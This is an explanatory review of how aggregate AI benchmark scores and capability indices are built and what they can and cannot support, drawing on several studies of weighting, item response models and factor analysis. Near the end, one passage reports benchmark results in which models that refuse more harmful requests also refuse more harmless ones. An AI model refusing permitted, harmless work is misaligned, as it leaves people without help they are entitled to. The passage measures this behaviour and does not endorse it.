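# Can one aggregate benchmark score support claims about prediction, explanation and reasoning in AI?

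## What is an aggregate benchmark score, and what is claimed from it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they usually report the result as a single number, such as the percentage of questions a system got right. An aggregate score is a single number that summarises results over many items or many benchmarks. People also cite aggregate scores to support claims about how a system will perform on new work, why it succeeds or fails, whether it reasons, and whether it is safe to release. Researchers still disagree about how far one number can support such different claims.

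### Ten answers, one number

Suppose a tester gives ten arithmetic problems, called items, to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The tester compares each answer with a key and marks it 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, which gives seven 1s and three 0s. A metric is the rule that turns answers into a result. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of items, which here is 7/10, or 70%.

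Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the same operation as an average of errors:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ is the set of test items, $x_i$ is a problem and $y_i$ is its answer in the key. The function $\ell$ sets the penalty when the model's answer $f(x_i)$ differs from $y_i$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error on the ten problems is 0.3 and the accuracy is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

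Testing a model requires software that passes it the problems, words the instructions, allows or forbids a calculator, and sets how many attempts count. This software is the harness, and the model and harness together are the system that a test runs. A model that scores 70% without a calculator may well score 90% with one. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, wants evaluators to record such conditions: the prompt, the procedure for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, the access to tools, and the scorer.

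Comparing results depends on that record. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. They describe a basic tenet of benchmarking, that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two results comes from the systems. When two models run under different harnesses, the difference could come from either the models or the software around them.

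### Three numbers with the same name

Suppose the same model also takes a reading test of 40 items and gets 36 right, which is 90%. Pooling all the items gives 43 right answers out of 50, or 86%. Averaging the two benchmark scores, 70% and 90%, gives 80%. The same answers produce different scores because pooling counts the reading test four times as much as the arithmetic test, since it has four times as many items, while averaging gives the two tests equal weight.

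A capability index is a third object that people call "the score". Analysts fit a statistical model to the results of many systems on many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and where each system falls on a single scale. A system's position is not a percentage, and it can shift when analysts add other systems to the fit, even if that system has answered no new items. Reynolds warns against treating accuracy and a fitted score as interchangeable. Rescaling both to run from zero to one does not make them interchangeable, because a difference of 0.10 still means something different on each.

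*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) proposes an ability profile, which reports a set of separate scores instead of combining them. It does so because a method that handles noisy data well may do badly when data are scarce.

### A tool for choosing between machines

The term "benchmark" comes from computer hardware. Buyers ran the same program on several computers to see which machine suited them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes this practice as fairly common by 1976. *More than Marketing?* (2024) also traces benchmarks to hardware, where they helped customers choose from a growing range of products.

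AI took up the method after a scandal about wasted money, which Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that accused speech recognition researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment".

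Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972. His group there compared algorithms on stable training and test data, using a metric that a computer could calculate and nobody could adjust afterwards. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and turned the method into a contest between research groups. This became the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same task with shared data and a scoring rule known in advance. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests made the field easier to enter and gave DARPA proof of gradual progress that it could use to defend its budget. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how the practice spread to machine learning as a whole, where public datasets doubled as benchmarks for decades.

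A funder needs little more than a shared test to find out whether this year's speech recogniser beats last year's. It hardly matters whether the test captures "understanding speech" in any deeper sense. Benchmarks were therefore used first for ranking, and Freiesleben and Zezulka count the public leaderboard among a benchmark's four components, along with the learning problem, the data and the metric. They also find it ironic that DARPA adopted the benchmarking framework to get away from grand talk of general intelligence, since researchers have now returned to such talk, citing benchmark scores.

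### What people claim from "the model scored 88%"

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 88% on a benchmark of 100 legal questions, each printed with the text a reader needs to answer it. People may then make at least six kinds of statement based on that score.

| Kind of claim | What someone says | What it adds to the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "It got 88 of these 100 questions right under this harness." | Nothing |
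| Measurement | "It has strong legal ability." | A property that nobody can observe directly |
| Prediction | "It will get most of our firm's questions right." | Cases outside the test |
| Explanation | "It beat the older model because of its new training data." | What would have happened with the old data |
| Reasoning | "It works the answers out from the text." | The process behind the answers |
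| Decision | "Our lawyers should use it." | Consequences, and the alternatives to using it |

Burden and colleagues distinguish between the top two rows. They treat a benchmark percentage as an observation and "low arithmetic capability" as a construct, a hidden factor that is supposed to explain the observations. The step from one to the other is easy to miss because people make it effortlessly in everyday talk.

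Reynolds explains what is wrong with it using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations always fit rival generalisations. The 88 right answers fit "good at legal reasoning", but they fit "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text" and "good at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions lead to the same predictions for all 100 items, but to different ones when a request requires the system to find the current law by itself. Another thousand questions of the old kind might not show which description is right.

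### Four roles, four burdens of proof

Reynolds sorts the uses of a score into four roles. One is description, where the score records what a stated procedure produced on the items tested, and its accuracy depends largely on calculation, sampling and scoring.

When an aggregate benchmark score is used as a measure, it represents a capability. Reynolds asks for the kinds of evidence that psychologists demand of their own tests. The items should cover the capability, and results on different items should relate to each other as the theory of that capability implies. Evidence should also show how the system produces its answers and whether the score agrees with signs of the same capability outside the benchmark.

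A claim that a score predicts something has to be tested on new cases like those it is meant to cover, counted in the unit the claim is about. People often get the unit wrong. If a law firm tries one application on 400 research requests and records the defects in its drafts, it learns a lot about that application but nothing about whether benchmark scores predict defects, because the application has the same score on all 400 requests. A claim about benchmark scores compares systems, so the firm would have to run several systems with different scores on the same requests.

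Using the score to make a decision also requires a defensible link between it and the consequences, the feasible policies, and the people affected. Reynolds's law firm could use no assistant, take search suggestions only, accept drafts with line-by-line review, or accept drafts with a lighter check. It has to compare these options by the errors left in final memos and the minutes its lawyers spend, and a score of 88% on a question set provides neither figure. Reynolds recalls that vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucination, meaning invented content. Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had argued from the design of their tools rather than from a test score, but they too had not observed the finished product.

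Evidence that a score serves one role does not show that it serves the next. A score that comes out the same on every repetition is stable, but that does not establish what capability, if any, it measures. Still, a role does not always depend on the one before it. According to Reynolds, a score can predict some limited outcome without measuring any single capability, and a firm that samples its own requests can do without the benchmark.

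Explanation is not one of the four. Reynolds treats it separately, and says that a causal explanation requires interventions (deliberate changes to one factor with the others held fixed) or another design that can distinguish rival causes. A longer benchmark makes the score more precise but does not remove this requirement.

### The missing premises

If a score alone does not support a claim, something has to be added to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take their account of what to add from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. On Kane's argument-based view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. Other theorists place it in the test itself, but on Kane's view it makes no sense to call a benchmark valid before someone has said what they want to conclude from it. The two philosophers put the idea in one line:

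$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of added assumptions. The measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. For the legal benchmark, $M$ is the 88%, and $I$ might be that the model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. $A$ must then include, among other things, the assumption that the model did not train on the test questions. If any assumption in $A$ is false, the 88% is still the correct score, but it no longer supports the inference.

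Their procedure has four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. They illustrate it with the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. Contestants submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes at age 15, and all of them did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off.

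One might infer from the results on these six outcomes that life outcomes in general are inherently unpredictable. That inference assumes that the models were varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible predictor. It also assumes that the survey recorded the features that matter.

The evidence on these conditions is mixed. The 160 entries covered the relevant modelling approaches of the time, which counts in favour, but the data had 12,942 features for only 4,242 families. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found causes that the survey had not recorded. For example, one girl had better grades than predicted because of a strong network of people outside her immediate family. Another study, of people in their forties, reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale.

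Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop "inherently" and claim only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be weak, especially for young and marginalised people. Anyone who still wants to make the broader claim has to repeat the process with better evidence. Broader claims depend on more conditions, and Kane compares the steps in the inference to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if even one span fails.

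Most claims of any interest bundle several steps, and Freiesleben and Zezulka separate five that recur:

- Generalisation goes from the score on the test items to the expected score on further items of the same kind.
- Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks.
- Conceptualisation goes from performance across benchmarks to the task they stand for, such as image classification as a whole.
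- Predictability goes from the best scores of a set of models to the best that any model could achieve.
- Decision goes from performance on the task to a rule for action.

None of the five supports a claim about reasoning. For capabilities like reasoning, the two philosophers add further conditions, also adapted from Kane. A theory must define the capability and explain how it relates to others, and the test data must sample the observable behaviour that the theory links to the capability. They admit that decades of research on human cognition have shown such conditions to be hard to meet.

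## How many results are turned into one number, and what is lost?

The simplest way to turn several results into one number is a weighted average. An evaluator multiplies each component score by a weight and adds the products:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the scores on $k$ components, such as benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ add up to 1. One index of this kind is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) that each count for 25% of the total.

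Very different results can lead to the same total. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, gives the category scores behind Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. A model with 26.0 in all four categories would have the same total but twice the science score.

### Weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A scores 90 in coding and 50 in law, while system B scores 70 and 72.

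| System | Coding | Law | Equal weights | Weight of 0.6 on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 71 | 70.8 |

B leads by one point under equal weights, and A leads by 3.2 points when coding has a weight of 0.6. The two systems tie when the coding weight is 22/42, or about 0.52. Moving that weight from 0.50 to 0.53 therefore reverses the ranking, even though neither system's test results have changed.

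Weighting every task equally is also a choice. In a simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, a task about understanding sports counts as much as a task about causal reasoning. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, complain that researchers seldom explain such decisions, even though the conclusions depend heavily on them.

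Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence. Reynolds points out that components whose scores vary by different amounts can contribute unequally to a total. If ten systems' coding scores range from 20 to 90 and their law scores only from 68 to 72, an equally weighted average will rank the systems almost entirely by coding.

### When can scores be added and traded?

Adding scores makes sense only if a point on one component means the same as a point on another, a condition Reynolds calls commensurability. This is doubtful even when both scores are percentages. An average with equal weights treats a coding system's rise from 90% to 95% the same as a legal system's rise from 50% to 55%, although the first halves the errors and the second removes a tenth of them. The coding questions may also have been easier.

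Compensability means that a gain on one component can offset a failure on another. A weighted average always allows this, and the weights determine how large the gain must be. With weights of 0.6 on coding and 0.4 on law, each extra point in coding offsets a loss of 1.5 points in law. A's 20-point lead in coding therefore offsets a deficit of up to 30 points in law. Its actual deficit is 22 points, so A has the higher average.

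Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the score is for. It may be acceptable for a rough overview of two systems, but good code doesn't help a law firm when a legal memo is wrong. The firm could instead rank the systems by each one's lower score, 50 for A and 70 for B, but that would ignore A's strength in coding.

Even when scores are in the same unit, a high score on one task may not make up for a low score on another. Suppose a firm counts the defective memos an AI system writes for two kinds of legal request, one about termination clauses and one about notice periods. The firm can add the counts because it counts defects in the same way for both. But if it wants to use the system for both kinds of request, success with termination clauses doesn't make up for failure with notice periods.

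### How Epoch builds its index

A more practical problem with a weighted average is that it requires a score for every system on every component. Results collected over several years have large gaps, because new benchmarks are too hard for old models and old ones are too easy for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. Averaging only the available scores for each model would favor models tested on easier benchmarks.

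Their solution is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

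The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
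| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one. On the logistic curve, these scores put X's capability 13.86 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 13.86 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore about 27.7 points harder.

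Suppose model W took only the old benchmark, model Y took only the new one, and both scored 50%. Each model's capability then equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took, so Y's capability is 27.7 points above W's, even though they took no test in common. The formula also gives an estimate of Y's missing score on the old benchmark, about 94%.

The estimates in the example all depend on X. If X had seen the old benchmark's questions in training, its 80% would be too high and so would the estimated gap. Real fits use many linking models and also estimate the slopes. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible capability values for each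 model. It publishes the mean and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability, given the statistical model.

The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as 0%, and corrects for known errors in a benchmark so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. If a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning effort, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark. The index is therefore meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do, which may be better than what a user gets from the default setting.

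The scale still needs a zero and a unit, because the data determine neither. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference $C_m - D_b$ as it was, so no predicted score changes. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties and halving all slopes doesn't change the predicted scores either. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

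### What a difference in points means

Epoch AI acknowledges that a score of 150 means nothing by itself, but differences between models' scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The two rises are equal because of the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

The same gain in capability can still raise benchmark scores by very different amounts. In the table, going from a capability of 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. At 180, another ten points would add almost nothing on ARC-AGI, because the expected score is already above 99%. Epoch also compared the index with a measure outside the formula, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When the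 index came out, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

A model can rank higher on the index than another and still score lower on a particular benchmark. In data from an earlier fit, Epoch AI put the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 133.6 and GPT-4.1 nano at 129.9, but on OTIS Mock AIME, a benchmark of competition mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% and GPT-4.1 nano scored 29%. So, as in a weighted average, strong results elsewhere can make up for weak mathematics. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and chose to use one mainly because it was the simplest approach to try.

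The choice of benchmarks affects how much each kind of task counts, even though nobody at Epoch sets the weights by hand. The fit uses one average score per benchmark, whether it has 16,000 questions or a few dozen. In a thought experiment, Ho and colleagues show that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, although no answer would change. They also suspect that their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A highly specialised model may get a low position even if it is very good in its own field.

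The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

Still, comparing models over many years would be very hard without an index of this kind. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande. A single benchmark shows no difference between two models if both are far below or both are far above its level. Linking benchmarks of different difficulty can reveal the difference, using results that other people have already produced.

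### The same average from different answers

Some information disappears even when an evaluator uses a single benchmark and never changes the weights. Suppose a system answers $N$ items under ordinary conditions and then again after someone has altered the prompt. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in its score on item $i$, where scores run from 0 to 1. Reynolds defines the net change as the average of these changes:

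$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

If one item improves by 0.20 and another gets worse by 0.20, the net change over the two is zero. To detect such cancellation, Reynolds borrows two statistics from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*. Item instability averages the size of each change and ignores its direction:

$$\mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|$$

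Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the items that got worse by the most, for example the worst tenth. With the changes in order from the lowest, $\delta_{(1)}$, to the highest, and with $m$ items in the tail, it is:

$$\mathrm{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_{(j)}$$

The minus sign makes a loss positive. Reynolds then constructs three states of 100 items in which the net change is always zero.

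| State | What happens to the 100 items | Net change | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No item changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | No item changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss in state C is the average harm on whatever outcome matters to the user, such as the chance of a serious mistake in a finished memo. Someone who knows only the net change can't tell the three states apart. Item instability and worst-tail degradation reveal state B, in which the result on every item has changed. But neither can separate A from C, because a failure that is equally bad before and after the alteration cancels out in the subtraction. An evaluator can find that failure only by looking at the losses themselves, which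 is why Reynolds insists that a stable system may still be unsafe.

Real results can look like state B. Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless invented words before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, they asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4.1 got 78.0% right without the text, and adding the text produced a net change of 0.0 points. Yet its item instability was 4.3 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 19.7 points. The largest such fall was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the net change was −3.0 points.

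Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark that Reynolds summarises, the median net change (ignoring sign) was 0.0068, or less than one percentage point, while the median item instability was 0.0678, or nearly seven points.

Part of that difference is noise. With only 20 answers per condition, an item will often appear to change even if the added text has no effect, and these random changes can't cancel out once their signs are removed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the instability due to chance by drawing both conditions from the answers without added text, then subtracted it. The median of their 32 corrected figures is about 0.04, so noise probably accounts for a good part of Reynolds's 0.0678. The corrected median is still about six times the median net change, which is good evidence of cancellation.

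Reynolds stresses that the 32 comparisons are not independent, because the models answered the same questions and some of the models are closely related. The comparisons describe this dataset, and we can't infer from them how common such cancellation is in other evaluations. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level, and Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning can partly reduce the instability. Evaluators can't solve the problem by removing a few troublesome questions, because on MMLU-Pro the changes in one model's answers were on average uncorrelated with the changes in another's.

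### Averages over unequal groups

Three years earlier, Burnell and colleagues had criticised the reliance on aggregate scores, using an example in which the conditions stay the same. A system that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time. When researchers broke the result down by group, they found that the system misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time.

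The overall accuracy depends on who is in the test set. If a test set contained only these two groups, in equal numbers, the system would be right about 82% of the time. If darker-skinned women made up a tenth of the faces instead, the same system would be right about 96% of the time, even though its error rate for each group hadn't changed. The mix of items in a benchmark therefore weights the results, even when nobody has chosen it for that purpose.

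A system with a better average can also fail on cases that the worse performer gets right. Burnell and colleagues cite an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that looked only at the averages might replace the radiologists, even though these cases are a reason to use both.

As a remedy, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting results by group and by type of item, but they acknowledge that this requires someone to label the items and leaves fewer items in each group than in the whole test. If a system gets 70% of a large pool of questions right, a random sample of 1,000 estimates that figure with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 with the same accuracy, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so a gap between two small groups may well be due to chance.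 Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied test sets, naming features in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons. In their view, the right level of detail depends on what a failure of the system could lead to.

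## Does one number measure one capability?

Scores can be averaged even if they have nothing in common. A capability index puts every system on one scale, which requires the further assumption that all its benchmarks test a single underlying quantity. Researchers check this assumption by looking at how closely results on different benchmarks correlate. They also have to decide what it means for a test to measure a capability, and they disagree about that.

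### How closely do benchmarks agree?

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two sets of scores vary together. It is close to 1 if the models that score best in mathematics also score best in coding, close to 0 if a model's mathematics score doesn't help predict its coding score, and negative if the best models in one subject tend to be the worst in the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models and ignores how far apart their scores are.

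Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for 17 benchmarks, every pair of which shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In its notes on method, Epoch reverses the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, so the difference between them may not mean much. Model rankings on a coding benchmark therefore match those on a mathematics benchmark about as closely as they match those on another coding benchmark, and Epoch says this agreement motivated its index.

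Epoch also warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared. Its time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Fiction.liveBench, a reading benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

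### Components and factors

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, which principal component analysis (PCA) condenses. PCA usually starts by rescaling each benchmark's scores to have a variance of 1 across models. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

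*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, across twelve benchmarks in a snapshot of frontier models, the first component has a variance of 9.53 out of 12, or 79.4%. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, each component would account for about a twelfth of the total variance. Chance produces some pattern in any table of numbers, so analysts compare each component with its counterpart from random data of the same size. The first component from random data exceeded 1.79 only 5% of the time, and no later component from the benchmarks was larger than its random counterpart.

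A factor model goes further and assumes that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, lie behind the scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's benchmark scores and $f$ lists its level on each factor. The loadings in $L$ are how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and $e$ contains effects specific to one benchmark, such as that of an awkward answer format. PCA has no term like $e$, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the components, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

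Kearns describes two early studies that used factor models and reached different conclusions. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 AI models from a public leaderboard. They expected to find the separate abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no factor model with those abilities fitted acceptably. The factor model that did fit had a general factor behind every test, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

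Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it sounds. The fit of the three-factor solution was well below the usual standard, probably because there were so few models, and comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51.

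Later analyses mostly support a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor, and concludes from this that the benchmarks may be too similar. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variance to the first component, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. In the same study, HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had a correlation of just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam, which was not among the five.

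The first component is less dominant in Epoch AI's own data. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. A second component was on the borderline of what chance would produce. It has positive weights on benchmarks of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Epoch doesn't think this is an accident, since Anthropic, Claude's developer, has concentrated on coding agents.

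Even the questions in a single benchmark can vary in more than one way. *BenchScope* (2026) applies PCA to individual coding problems and finds that the first component accounts for 50.5% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench. Only the first two components stayed the same across different subsets of models, so it would be rash to name capabilities after the later ones.

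### A common factor out of unrelated skills

The choice of models can also create the first component. Suppose researchers test many models on coding and translation in each of three years. Within any one year, a model's coding score is unrelated to its translation score. The average score on both tests is 40 in the first year, 60 in the second and 80 in the third, with a standard deviation of 5 within each year.

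Now the researchers pool all three years. The yearly averages are 20 below the overall mean of 60, equal to it, and 20 above it, which contributes a variance of (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 266.7, to each skill. Both skills improve together from year to year, so the covariance, the variation they share, is also 266.7. Differences within a year add 5² = 25 to each skill's variance and nothing to the covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore:

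$$r = \frac{266.7}{266.7 + 25} \approx 0.91$$

The first component of a PCA on the pooled scores would account for 96% of the variance. In a PCA on any single year's scores, the two components would account for 50% each.

Someone choosing between a model from the first year and one from the third can rely on the pooled number. But it doesn't help with choosing among this year's models for translation, because their coding scores don't predict how well they translate.

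Epoch describes two possible worlds that would look much the same in benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The three-year example belongs to the contingent world. Epoch regards the Claude component as a little evidence for that world, because being excellent at agentic coding did not make models excellent at advanced mathematics. It suggests a better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained for. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. Such a test is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained for.

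### Is the common factor just model size?

Model size could play the same role as the year of release, because models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better on most tasks. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was a stand-in for size. He tested this on 4,395 open models, using their scores on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles.

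The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each score the value predicted from size alone. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

Kearns then fitted factor models with two changes. One lets size influence the abilities. The other transforms the scores, because an ordinary factor model assumes a straight line between ability and score. The transformation undoes an S-shaped curve much like the one in Epoch's index.

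| Scores | Does the model include size? | Largest factors, as shares of the variance the tasks have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the middle row of the table, the 72% factor disappears once the scores are transformed, before size enters the model, and adding size then changes almost nothing. This doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion and that including size exposes it. All three factors in the last row also rise with size, so they may still have much in common.

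The evidence for the new model as a whole is mixed too. Adding size improved the two criteria that penalise a model for complexity, but made the plain measures of fit slightly worse. Kearns also used the factors to predict results on a task left out of the fit. The average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method that uses PCA. The difference was not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

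Still, the table shows that the same answers can produce either one dominant factor or two large factors and a smaller third, depending on the curve the analyst assumes.

### Do tests of different things give different results?

The results of a mathematical reasoning benchmark should agree with those of other mathematics benchmarks, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with the results of a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. Kearns argues that if they agree with the quiz just as well, there is no evidence that the benchmark measures anything specifically mathematical.

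Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure. They dropped four that hardly separated the models and four whose results depended on answer formatting. For the remaining 48, they compared model rankings within and between groups.

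Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability agreed with each other, but they mostly failed to distinguish that capability from others. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other, and only summarisation was distinct from the others. Desai and colleagues also predicted held-out answers to individual questions, using either a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. A reasoning benchmark was therefore no easier to separate from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

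Many safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on one test of bias, or of refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly with rankings on other tests of the same concept. The benchmarks did separate one pair of concepts as intended, refusal and over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores.

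How well two sets of test results agreed sometimes depended more on the tests' format than on their subject. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared concept raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.138, while a shared answer format raised it by 0.275. When they classified format only by whether another language model graded the answers, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the concept no longer had a positive effect. Similarly, in bias tests, results for gender and race on one benchmark agreed better than results for gender on two different benchmarks.

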